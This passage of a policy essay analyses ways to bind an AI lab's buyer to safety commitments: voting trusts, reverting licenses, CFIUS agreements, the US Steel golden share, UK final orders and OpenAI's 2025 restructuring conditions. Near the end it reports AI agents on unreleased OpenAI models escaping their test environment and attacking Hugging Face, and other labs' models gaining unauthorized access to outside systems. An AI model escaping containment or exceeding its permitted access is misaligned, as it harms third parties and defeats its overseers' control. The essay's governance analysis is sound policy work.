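The buyer can get around the separation without buying more shares. Kwoka attributes the success of divestitures partly to "sharp boundaries", meaning that the divested business has no continuing ties to the merged company. An AI lab's boundaries are very blurred if it rents its chips from its largest investor and sells most of its output through that investor's cloud service. The investor can press for an early release by mentioning that the computing contract is up for renewal, much as Live Nation's promoters used concerts as leverage. The lab would need a long contract that the investor could not cancel over a safety decision, and preferably a second supplier.

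Keeping a lab independent could help or hurt safety. A separate lab can refuse its investor's request to launch a model early. But it has to raise money on its own, and investors like to see products. Another independent lab might also speed up the AI race, as OpenAI did when ChatGPT pushed Google to catch up.

### Voting shares in an outside trust

In the second arrangement, the buyer owns nearly all of the lab's economic value, while a trust with a safety purpose holds a special class of shares. These shares could allow the trust to elect a majority of the lab's directors or to veto releases. Some governments hold golden shares that work in a similar way.

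The AI company Anthropic has used this design without being acquired. It announced in 2023 that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, would gradually gain the right to elect most of its directors. Anthropic also said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. That is a sensible safeguard in a company with many stockholders. But the owner of a lab with only one stockholder would hold that supermajority immediately, so the lab's charter would have to leave the provision out.

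A trust improves on the Ben & Jerry's board because it can act without going to court. If the directors ignore the trust's concerns about a model, the trust can elect others. It also has standing as a stockholder if it needs to sue.

For an American buyer, the most measurable cost may be tax. A US parent can deduct a subsidiary's losses from its own profits only if it holds at least 80 percent of the subsidiary's voting power and value. A trust that elected most of the directors would put the buyer below that voting threshold. If the lab lost $5 billion a year, the buyer would lose an immediate annual deduction worth about $1 billion at the 21 percent federal rate, though the lab could deduct the losses from its own future profits. A trust with only a narrow veto and one director in six would probably avoid this cost, but it would have much less power.

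The buyer can most easily escape its safety commitments through gaps in their wording. Delaware law normally gives a class of shares a vote on charter amendments that damage its rights. But the owner may be able to avoid that vote by merging the lab into another of its companies and converting the trust's shares into cash. In 1998, Delaware's Supreme Court held that Avatex's preferred stockholders could vote on such a merger because the company's charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In an earlier case where the charter lacked those words, the stockholders had no vote. The trust's protection could therefore depend on whether the lab's charter includes that phrase. The trust would also need a veto over moving the lab's models, staff and computing budget to the buyer's other subsidiaries.

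In an ordinary Delaware corporation, even directors elected by the trust would owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, so the buyer could sue a director who delayed a profitable model for the public's sake. The lab should therefore become a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Stockholders need at least 2 percent of the shares to sue over a failure to strike that balance, so the trust should hold at least that much.

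This arrangement probably does the most for safety of the three, because the trust can have safety as its only purpose. But its value depends on the trustees. They would need technical staff, and the same independent funding and access to test results as a safety board. They may also be reluctant to dismiss a board of directors over a disagreement about one model, particularly if the researchers side with the buyer. They would be more likely to use a smaller power, a veto over releases.

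### Technology that reverts after a breach

The third arrangement puts the lab's intellectual property in a foundation, which licenses it to the buyer. The license covers the model weights, code and patents. It ends if the buyer releases a model without the safety board's approval.

The appeal is the size of the sanction. In the earlier example, an unapproved launch was worth $200 million to the buyer, and outsiders had a 30 percent chance of proving it. If the licensed technology is worth $20 billion, the expected sanction is $6 billion, or thirty times the gain. Unlike a fixed penalty, the sanction also grows as the technology becomes more valuable.

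The foundation might be unwilling to use a sanction this large, because it would be shutting down products that millions of people rely on, and possibly the source of its own income, over one launch. If it did so in only one proven case out of twenty, the expected sanction would fall to $300 million, only slightly more than the gain. A court might hesitate too. English judges can refuse to enforce a forfeiture that is out of all proportion to the breach, and a license that ends would probably be easier to defend than a clause that made the buyer hand over property it owned.

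The larger weakness is that AI technology becomes outdated quickly. Another British remedy shows how a licensee can stop needing its license. After Reckitt Benckiser bought the lubricant brand K-Y in 2015, it had to license the brand in Britain to Thornton & Ross, which launched its own replacement brand in 2023. The CMA considers this a promising sign, because it wanted a new competitor. The same process would defeat a safety commitment, because the buyer would use the licensed models for a year or two while it trained its own, and then the foundation could take back only what the buyer no longer needed. If the original technology had fallen to a tenth of its value, the expected sanction in the example would be $30 million, and a buyer who cared only about money would launch.

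The license would therefore have to cover every later model the buyer developed with the lab's code, data or staff. Buyers would resist this fiercely because one purchase could put their entire AI business at risk, and lenders would dislike it too. Once the buyer's own research had mixed with the lab's, as happened with Google's Gemini models, the two sides could also argue for years over which models the license covered.

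Reversion cannot undo a release, and it may make the weights less secure. The buyer would have to delete its copies, which is hard to verify, and the foundation would have to protect weights that thieves and governments might want. A small foundation would probably protect them less well than a large technology company.

A milder penalty than ending the license might work better. After a proven breach, the buyer could lose the right to sell the model involved for six months, and the foundation could take the profits from any sales the buyer had already made. A foundation would be much more willing to impose this penalty, and it would remove the buyer's reason for launching early.

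## National security agreements and golden shares

At some companies, outsiders already vote the owner's shares or can veto its decisions, and founders might want the same arrangements for an AI lab. Governments impose these arrangements when a buyer acquires a business that matters to national security. In the US, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) does this.

### How CFIUS negotiates an agreement

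A foreign buyer usually notifies CFIUS before closing the deal. CFIUS has up to 45 days to review the purchase and up to 45 more to investigate it. If it finds a risk that other laws don't cover, it can clear the purchase with conditions or refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it. Clearance normally protects the buyer from a later order to sell, so the buyer has a strong reason to accept the conditions.

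The conditions go into a national security agreement, a contract between the companies and the government. *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a commentary in the Harvard Law Review, notes that the law requires each agreement to be effective, to allow compliance and to enable monitoring. CFIUS's annual report for 2025 lists typical terms. The American company may have to keep certain technology away from its new parent, separate its computer networks, and appoint a security officer and a director whom the government has approved. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, approved Americans vote the foreign owner's shares, so the owner keeps the profits but gives up most of its control. This arrangement resembles the outside trust that could hold voting shares in an AI lab.

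The Treasury and at least one other agency monitor each agreement. The company must report its own actual and suspected breaches. Many agreements also provide for outside auditors or monitors, who do much the same work as the monitoring trustees in European mergers. Officials visit sites to interview executives and ordinary staff, inspect records, and check who has access to buildings and systems. Unlike Google's trustee in the Fitbit case, the security officer works inside the company every day.

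At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, down from 242 a year earlier. It made 40 site visits that year, about half the 79 it made in 2024, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Even if every visit went to a different company, about five in six agreements got no visit. Lapses in government funding paused the deadlines for CFIUS cases for more than 120 days in 2025, which probably explains part of the drop. CFIUS acknowledged that many breaches do not lead to a penalty. It disclosed no fines for breaking agreements in 2025, though Pillsbury cautions that this does not prove there were none.

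CFIUS also attaches conditions to fewer deals than it used to. It did so in about 14 percent of notified transactions in 2022, 15 percent in 2023 and 8 percent in 2024, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026*. CFIUS's own figure for 2025 is about 7 percent. In February 2025 the Trump administration adopted a policy of preferring actions that a company can finish within a set time over "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations", as quoted by A&O Shearman. A rule against releasing models without a safety board's approval is a perpetual obligation. But four months later the same administration demanded a perpetual obligation from the buyer of US Steel, so it will make exceptions to the policy when the president wants something badly enough.

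### The fines

CFIUS lists nine fines since 2018, totaling about $91 million. One was for forged documents and other false statements, and the rest were for breaking agreements or orders.

| Year | The breach | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A company repeatedly broke its agreement, and failed to set up security policies or report adequately | $1 million |
| 2023 | A company twice failed to keep a notice of its foreign ownership on its website | $990,000 |
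| 2024 | Majority shareholders removed every independent director | $8.5 million |
| 2024 | Sensitive assets did not reach the subsidiary that was meant to protect them | $18 million, part of which CFIUS could waive, and the foreign buyer had to sell its interest in the subsidiary |
| 2024 | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to data and to report some incidents promptly | $60 million |

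The $8.5 million case resembles what Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's, but it ended differently. Once the independent directors were gone, the company had no security director and the board's security committee stopped functioning. CFIUS did not have to argue about whether the shareholders had been entitled to remove anyone, because the company had a duty to keep the committee working and broke that duty once the committee was empty. A contract for an AI lab could copy this by making the buyer answerable whenever the safety board lacks enough members to vote, whatever the reason. This would give the buyer an incentive to fill empty seats quickly.

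### T-Mobile and Sprint

T-Mobile, an American mobile network controlled by Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a national security agreement in 2018 so that it could merge with its rival Sprint. The agreement required T-Mobile to take appropriate measures against unauthorized access to certain sensitive data and to report incidents promptly.

The merger closed in April 2020. CFIUS found that T-Mobile failed in both duties between August 2020 and June 2021, and that the late reports delayed its own investigation. It concluded that the breaches had harmed national security. T-Mobile blamed technical problems from combining its business with Sprint's, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

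The $60 million fine, announced in August 2024, is the largest on CFIUS's list. It was about a quarter of one percent of the $23 billion that T-Mobile paid for Sprint. T-Mobile's revenue in 2024 was about $81 billion, so it took in the amount of the fine roughly every six and a half hours. CFIUS could have imposed a much larger fine, because its regulations allow fines as high as the value of the whole transaction.

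A fine of this size may be enough to deter carelessness. T-Mobile seems to have gained nothing from the lapse beyond whatever it saved on data security, and $60 million would pay for many security engineers. But such a fine would do little to deter a deliberate breach. In the earlier example, launching a model without the board's approval was worth $200 million to the buyer, who would launch even if a $60 million fine were certain.

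The public learned T-Mobile's name because the company had already disclosed its agreement. CFIUS has a legal duty of confidentiality, and its list names none of the other eight offenders. Anonymity spares them much of the reputational damage that might have made up for small fines. AI founders choosing between two foreign buyers could not tell from the list whether either had broken an agreement before.

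### The golden share in US Steel

Nippon Steel, a Japanese steelmaker, agreed to buy US Steel in December 2023. President Biden blocked the purchase on national security grounds in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and then changed Biden's order. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, which contains the change, prohibits the purchase unless the companies sign a national security agreement and "remain in compliance thereafter". Nippon could therefore lose the whole company, for which it paid $14.2 billion, over a serious breach. This is a far heavier penalty than T-Mobile's fine, but a president would be very unlikely to impose it for a minor breach such as a late report.

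Nippon promised to invest about $11 billion in US Steel by 2028, maintain its production capacity in the United States, and put American citizens on the board and in key management jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that the companies did not release the agreement when the deal closed. But US Steel had to file its new corporate charter with securities regulators, so the terms of the golden share are public.

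The golden share is a single preferred share with no economic value. It lets the president appoint one director and requires US Steel to get written consent before making certain decisions. S&P Global (2025) reports that these include changing the company's name, moving its headquarters and cutting the promised investment. US Steel also cannot close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before June 18, 2027, or any other plant before June 18, 2035. There are exceptions for temporary idling and natural disasters.

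Nippon wanted the share to expire after three or four years, according to The Spokesman-Review, but Trump's officials insisted that it last forever. The share is permanent, but its protection for Granite City expires after two years. Negotiators of a permanent veto over AI releases should check whether any of its powers expire.

While Trump is president, he or someone he chooses holds the right of consent. Afterwards it passes to the Treasury and the Commerce Department. The Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) stressed that the right is tied to Trump personally, but the practical difference is modest because both departments answer to the sitting president. Trump (2025) handed the consent powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, in a letter of November 20, 2025, and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer in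 the same department, as the government's director. Shapiro is independent of Nippon but works for the administration that appointed him.

### Granite City

The golden share's first test came within three months. In early September 2025, US Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City that it would stop processing steel there in November but keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called US Steel's chief executive, Dave Burritt, and, according to Fortune (2025), said he would not allow the plan and that Trump would use the golden share. US Steel reversed its decision within days.

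*Tools of Statecraft* says the government used its veto here. The White House, quoted in Transport Topics, said it blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". On that account, the government never issued a formal refusal or gave written reasons, and nobody had to decide whether a plant whose workers stay on the payroll is "idle". US Steel could have argued that the stoppage was temporary, which the charter allows, but it gave in without doing so, presumably because it would need the administration's goodwill again.

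US Steel had told its workers about the plan before Lutnick called, so the government also seems to have found out by chance, or at least late. The delay did not matter with a steel plant, where 800 people knew the plan two months ahead. If an AI lab gave its own engineers an unapproved model, far fewer people would know, and the lab would not have to give notice beforehand.

The workers cannot use this veto themselves. It does not stop US Steel from moving jobs to non-union plants, which had been one of the United Steelworkers' main fears, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). Alvin Velazquez, a law professor quoted in the article, thought the share could help the union under a reliably pro-union president, but called it a "wild card" under one who was not. The union bargained instead for protection that it can enforce without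 asking the president. Its November 2026 contract commits US Steel to invest $4.5 billion in plants where the union represents the workers, according to Inside INdiana Business' *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract* (2026).

### How a veto differs from a promise

An owner bound only by a promise can break it and enjoy the result while someone else has to discover the breach, find a court that will hear the case, and prove it. Under a veto, the owner needs the holder's consent before acting. The holder can stop the plan by doing nothing, and the owner has to sue if it thinks the refusal is wrong. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the owner no longer has residual control over that decision.

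US Steel's charter goes further and makes any act without the required consent "null and void", according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. This works very well for acts that exist only in law. A merger without consent, for example, would have no legal effect, and banks and counterparties would refuse to take part in it.

It works less well for physical acts, such as letting a furnace go cold, because a charter cannot reverse them. Releasing an AI model can be a legal or a physical act. Licensing the model to a business customer is a legal act, and the customer's lawyers would want proof of the safety board's consent before signing. But publishing the weights is a physical act, and anyone who has downloaded them has a working copy regardless of the charter. A veto over releases would therefore also need a technical lock.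 For example, the lab could store its weights so that nobody can export them or open them to customers without a cryptographic key that the board holds.

A veto can stop a launch, but it cannot make a lab run better tests or hire safety researchers. The holder can also trade the veto away. When a plant closure needs a president's consent, for example, the company can offer something in return, and the plant's workers have no say in the bargain.

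### Final orders in Britain

Britain's National Security and Investment Act also covers domestic buyers. In March 2025, for instance, the government put conditions on one British company's purchase of another (UK government, *Acquisition of Amiosec Limited by Pen10 Ltd*, 2025). Buyers must notify the government of certain deals in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. The government clears most of them in a first review of 30 working days (Clifford Chance, 2025). It can call in the others for a detailed assessment, then clear the deal or make a final order, which imposes binding conditions or blocks it. It can also unwind a deal that has already closed.

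The most recent example is the final order on Airbus's purchase of Ultra Cyber, a British cybersecurity company with more than 200 employees. Airbus agreed to the purchase in March 2026, and the order took effect on December 2. It lets Airbus buy the whole company on condition that the business meets agreed standards of security and corporate governance and keeps supplying the British government. The published order names these areas but does not disclose every commitment, according to Business Quarter's *Government imposes conditions on Airbus acquisition* (2026).

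Other orders have come closer to a safety board. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* describes an order that reserved certain decisions to the board of the chip design firm Agile Analog and required some of its directors to pass security vetting. Another order, covering the stake in Vodafone held by the Emirati telecoms group e&, required a national security committee to supervise sensitive operations. A British minister who wanted a release board at an AI lab could start from these orders and would mainly have to change what the board oversees.

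The maximum penalties are severe. Breaking a final order is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and the government can fine a company up to 5 percent of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is more. For Alphabet, 5 percent of 2024 revenue would be about $17.5 billion, nearly 300 times what T-Mobile paid. Ministers have also been willing to undo acquisitions. In November 2024 they ordered the owner of the chip designer FTDI to sell it, and the High Court refused to suspend the order while it heard the owner's challenge (*FTDI Holding Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor*).

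If Google were buying DeepMind today, it would very probably have to notify the British government. But most buyers face no conditions. In the year to March 2026, the government assessed 1,220 notifications and allowed eight acquisitions subject to a final order.

### Would these powers protect AI safety?

Even when the buyer is foreign, CFIUS's task is limited to addressing risks that arise from the transaction. If a lab's model could help someone make a pathogen, the danger is much the same under a Japanese owner as under an American one. CFIUS could easily justify keeping the model's weights away from a foreign parent, but it would find it harder to justify requiring the lab to be more careful than it was before the sale.

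A determined president could get around that. *Tools of Statecraft*, which describes the golden share as a welcome and useful new tool, points out that the law lets the president consider any factor he thinks appropriate, and that courts cannot review his finding of a threat. This legal argument seems right, but by the same argument a president could decide that a lab threatens national security by releasing its models too slowly.

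The conditions that governments have demanded often protect production and supply. Almost every veto in US Steel's charter lets the government stop the company from shrinking or leaving. The Airbus order requires continued supply, and CFIUS lists assurances of supply among its usual terms. For an AI lab, the equivalent of a ban on idling plants would be a ban on shutting down a data center, and a duty to supply could oblige the lab to keep serving a model that its own safety board wanted to withdraw. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that this worry is realistic.

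Secrecy would make such a conflict hard to see. A lab's employees and outside evaluators might know that it had a national security agreement without knowing the terms. If the lab then released a model early, the employees and evaluators could not tell whether it was breaking the agreement or obeying it.

Government consent could still be a useful second safeguard. A government has intelligence about misuse that no private board can match, and power over a buyer that founders lack. The specimen clause could require consent from both the safety board and the government for the most dangerous models, with neither able to order a release or consent on the other's behalf. The clause should also give the board an explicit right to withdraw a model, and any promise to supply the government should exclude models the board has withdrawn. The founders would need to settle that exclusion before the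 security review ends, because a contract with the buyer cannot override a condition the government has already imposed.

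## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring: safety conditions set by attorneys general

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached explicit safety conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. The restructuring was not an acquisition, but it did change the control of a leading AI lab. One condition lets a safety committee stop a model's release, which is very close to the specimen clause.

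Before the 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the business that makes ChatGPT. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn that business into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's oversight of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware resisted, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and Microsoft holds 27 percent, according to Fortune (2026). The foundation controls the company despite its minority stake because it also holds a special class of stock that elects the directors.

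### Why two states had a say

OpenAI incorporated in Delaware in December 2015 as a corporation without stockholders and also registered as a charity in California. A charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are usually too numerous and scattered to sue, so the law makes a public official responsible for enforcing its purpose. In Delaware, that official is the attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Her office's announcement, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025), identifies the beneficiaries she represented as "all of humanity".

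California's power comes from its Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. The act makes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, according to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between the California Attorney General's Office and OpenAI. The act also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

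Both powers concern a charity's property, and control of the company was one of the nonprofit's most valuable assets. If the nonprofit had given up that control for too little, either attorney general could have asked a court to stop the deal. OpenAI and its investors wanted to avoid going to court, so each office could demand conditions in return for not objecting. Safety conditions suited this power well because the charity exists to ensure that AGI benefits everyone.

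### The conditions

The two states obtained largely the same terms, which California's memorandum sets out in 28 numbered paragraphs.

The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board, oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and cannot sit on the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the information its directors regularly receive.

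A power to halt releases is weaker than the specimen clause in one respect, because the company can release the model if the committee does nothing. The memorandum deals with this by requiring the nonprofit and the company to have a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.

The company's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. This should give directors a strong defense if an investor sues them for delaying a profitable model.

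While the nonprofit holds its special Class N shares, it has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole", so investors may have a similar one. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or amend its charter in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N shares, "including by way of merger or otherwise". That wording closely resembles the phrase that gave Avatex's preferred stockholders their vote.

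The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority, but with no minimum period. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance.

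The San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes over the memorandum, which ends only if both sides agree in writing. It includes no fixed fine, no deadline for correcting a breach and no monitoring trustee.

### Testing the conditions

Of the five requirements for a binding commitment, the conditions best meet the one for standing, because a public official can sue without owning shares or proving a personal loss. How well they meet the other four varies more from term to term.

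| Term | Can outsiders check it? | What California receives | How it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee can halt releases | Only if somebody discloses a halt | Advance notice of material changes | The nonprofit's board can change it after giving notice |
| Committee's approval right | No, because the contract is private | The contract and any material amendments | The nonprofit and the company can amend it together |
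| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The charter is public, but the directors' reasons are not | No specific reports | By amending the charter, though the memorandum requires the rule |
| Nonprofit appoints the directors | Yes | 21 days' notice of a cut in its rights | The nonprofit's board can give up its Class N shares |
| Company reports on its mission every year | Yes | The public report | Only with California's agreement |

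Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the memorandum. If the company released a model over the committee's objection, California would probably have to make the nonprofit use its powers or find another legal basis for suing the company. The nonprofit could enforce its own contract against the company, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people deciding whether to sue would be judging their own conduct. The memorandum doesn't give committee members the right to sue in their own names, which the Ben & Jerry's directors turned out to need.

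Outsiders can check very little of OpenAI's compliance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by a coalition critical of the restructuring, reviewed 20 commitments in September. The coalition could confirm compliance with five and presumed compliance with another eight because it saw no sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially breached, including the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues.

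California's officials can learn more than the public, but they have much less access than the trustee who monitors Google's Fitbit promises. Senior company staff must be available to meet them every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" for these meetings. An assertive official could read that phrase broadly, but the memorandum does not expressly require OpenAI to report safety incidents or the safety committee's decisions, and it schedules no meetings with that committee. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review transactions that need 21 days' notice.

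A court could order OpenAI to comply, and charity law lets an attorney general seek to remove directors who seriously abuse their position. Undoing the restructuring would be harder. California's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given it accurate information, but each new investor makes a late objection more disruptive.

The terms would give California some influence over a future sale of OpenAI. A buyer would need the nonprofit's written approval, and the attorney general would get at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit gave it. An attorney general who wanted to stop the sale would have about three weeks to prepare a case and persuade a judge to intervene, because the notice requirement doesn't include a veto. If the nonprofit gave up its Class N shares, it would also lose its appointment and approval rights.

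California also has an economic interest in OpenAI's success. The memorandum opens with praise for the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings the state, and its first term keeps both headquarters there. An attorney general who wants a large employer to stay may hesitate to threaten it with the harshest remedies.

### What the committee has done

Kolter testified about the committee's record in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward profit. He said the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and had held up other models by asking for more information before its final review. He said the committee had met no resistance. DeepMind's safety board, by comparison, met once and made no decisions.

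The testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long, and whether it did so before or after the restructuring, and the public does not know these details. The record also does not show what would happen if the company refused a request.

The committee's authority faced a harder test in July 2026, when AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, for roughly two and a half days. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

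The committee's power to halt a release could not prevent the damage, because the models caused it before OpenAI had released them. The committee also oversees model development, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told it about the earlier warning signs. The duty to consider only the mission applies to directors, but employees seem to have made the day-to-day decisions about the tests. Like the committee's power to halt releases, the specimen clause doesn't cover models before release. A better version would require the board's approval before the lab ran its most capable models in any environment from which they might reach the internet.

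OpenAI said afterward that the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the resources to do this, because its members are part-time directors and there is no public sign that they have dedicated staff. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. But if the committee has to rely on the company's staff for facts, it will find it hard to contradict them.

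On September 9 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. He does not sit on the company's board, so his appointment met the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director about six weeks before the deadline. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI has published very little about the committee's work that anyone could verify.

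### California sues

Bonta announced an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena on September 30, and sued OpenAI on November 16. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit and the company as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous and misled the public about its safeguards. It also repeats verbatim Christiano's warning of a "meaningful risk" of losing control, and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees.

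Bonta based the suit on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, rather than on charity law. Both laws apply directly to the company, and a claim about misleading statements avoids a dispute over what directors were thinking when they made a safety decision. The memorandum reserves the attorney general's other rights, so signing it did not prevent such a suit.

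According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the company had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than redacted messages, blog posts and other public material. If that is true, a year of scheduled meetings had not given California the information it needed, and even subpoenas had worked badly.

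The state is seeking court orders to end the alleged practices, any profits the defendants made from them, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. The orders probably matter more than the penalties, because a judge could use them to impose the outside monitoring that the memorandum left out.

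OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His first point has some support. The coalition Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though it considered OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

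Delaware does not appear to have sued OpenAI over the conditions, and no court seems to have interpreted them. A federal judge in the Musk case refused to halt the restructuring while the suit continued, but that was in March 2025, seven months before the conditions existed.

OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares on a stock exchange in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive the listing. Nothing in the memorandum ends them when the company lists, but new stockholders would add to the pressure for revenue. However, securities law would probably require OpenAI to publish more about its governance, as it required disclosure about the golden share in US Steel. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities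 and Exchange Commission to examine chief executive Sam Altman's business dealings before the listing.

### Too weak, or the best available?

More than 60 California nonprofits objected to the deal itself and wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent charity, LAist reported. They cited the health insurer Blue Cross of California, whose conversion to a for-profit company in the 1990s funded two independent foundations. Such a transfer would have removed the conflict of interest on the two boards. But it might also have left the charity with a great deal of money and no say over OpenAI's models, unless it had kept the Class N shares.

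The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but it took him back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The episode supports Weissman's larger point, since the board had full legal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not sustain the decision. Kolter's later testimony is evidence against Weissman's view, though delaying a model is a much smaller confrontation than dismissing a chief executive.

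Critics also point out that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in a tax filing, and a scholar quoted by Fortune took this as a sign that profits now came before safety. But the memorandum protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI does not appear to have changed since the restructuring. The shorter statement in the tax filing may therefore reflect the company's priorities without breaching the agreement.

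The officials who negotiated the conditions compare them with OpenAI's first plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost oversight of the business. Jennings said the final structure "requires primacy for safety and security". In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that charitable assets served their intended purpose. Senator Coons, who supported the agreement, argued in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) that the nonprofit kept control while the company gained the flexibility to compete. OpenAI's leaders made a similar case and added that the nonprofit now had far more money for its mission. By September 2026 the nonprofit's stake was worth close to $200 billion.

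Even some opponents accept part of this defense. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) judged the outcome contrary to the charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal. That seems fair, because the attorneys general obtained a real power to stop releases and a clear rule about what directors may consider. They were less successful in making the people who hold those powers independent of the company, and they left themselves no reliable way to find out how the powers were being used. An independent staff for the committee and a duty to report incidents to both states would have fixed much of this with little burden on OpenAI.

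### A lab with no charitable owner

Charity law gave the two states this leverage because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When a lab that began as an ordinary company, as DeepMind did, is sold, no public representative has the right to be heard beforehand on behalf of the people its safety promises are meant to protect.

Becoming a public benefit corporation does not solve this. Its directors owe no primary duty to the mission unless the company's certificate of incorporation adds one, as Not For Private Gain (2025) explained to the attorneys general during the negotiations. Only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance profit and purpose, and after an acquisition the buyer is usually the only stockholder.

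States can still use their general laws against such a lab. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman for deceptive practices in June 2026 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*), and that kind of claim doesn't depend on a charity being involved. But these laws mostly apply after a company has misled or harmed somebody. They also give cautious lawyers a reason to advise labs to promise less, because a company that makes no safety claims is harder to accuse of deception.

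Founders who give an outside trust a veto over releases could make the trust a charity, so that the state attorney general would supervise how the trustees used the veto. The attorney general could intervene if the trustees sold the veto for too little or ignored the charity's purpose. US tax law restricts how much voting stock a private foundation can hold, so a narrow veto would be easier to arrange than control of the board. The founders would also need to write safety into the charity's purpose from the start, because an attorney general can hold a charity only to the purpose it has adopted.

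## AI deals that escape merger conditions, and laws that follow the developer

The buyer of a lab with no charitable owner mostly has to deal with merger authorities. It can avoid much of their scrutiny through a license-and-hire deal, in which a large firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff instead of buying the company. The start-up stays in business under its existing owners.

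### Microsoft and Inflection

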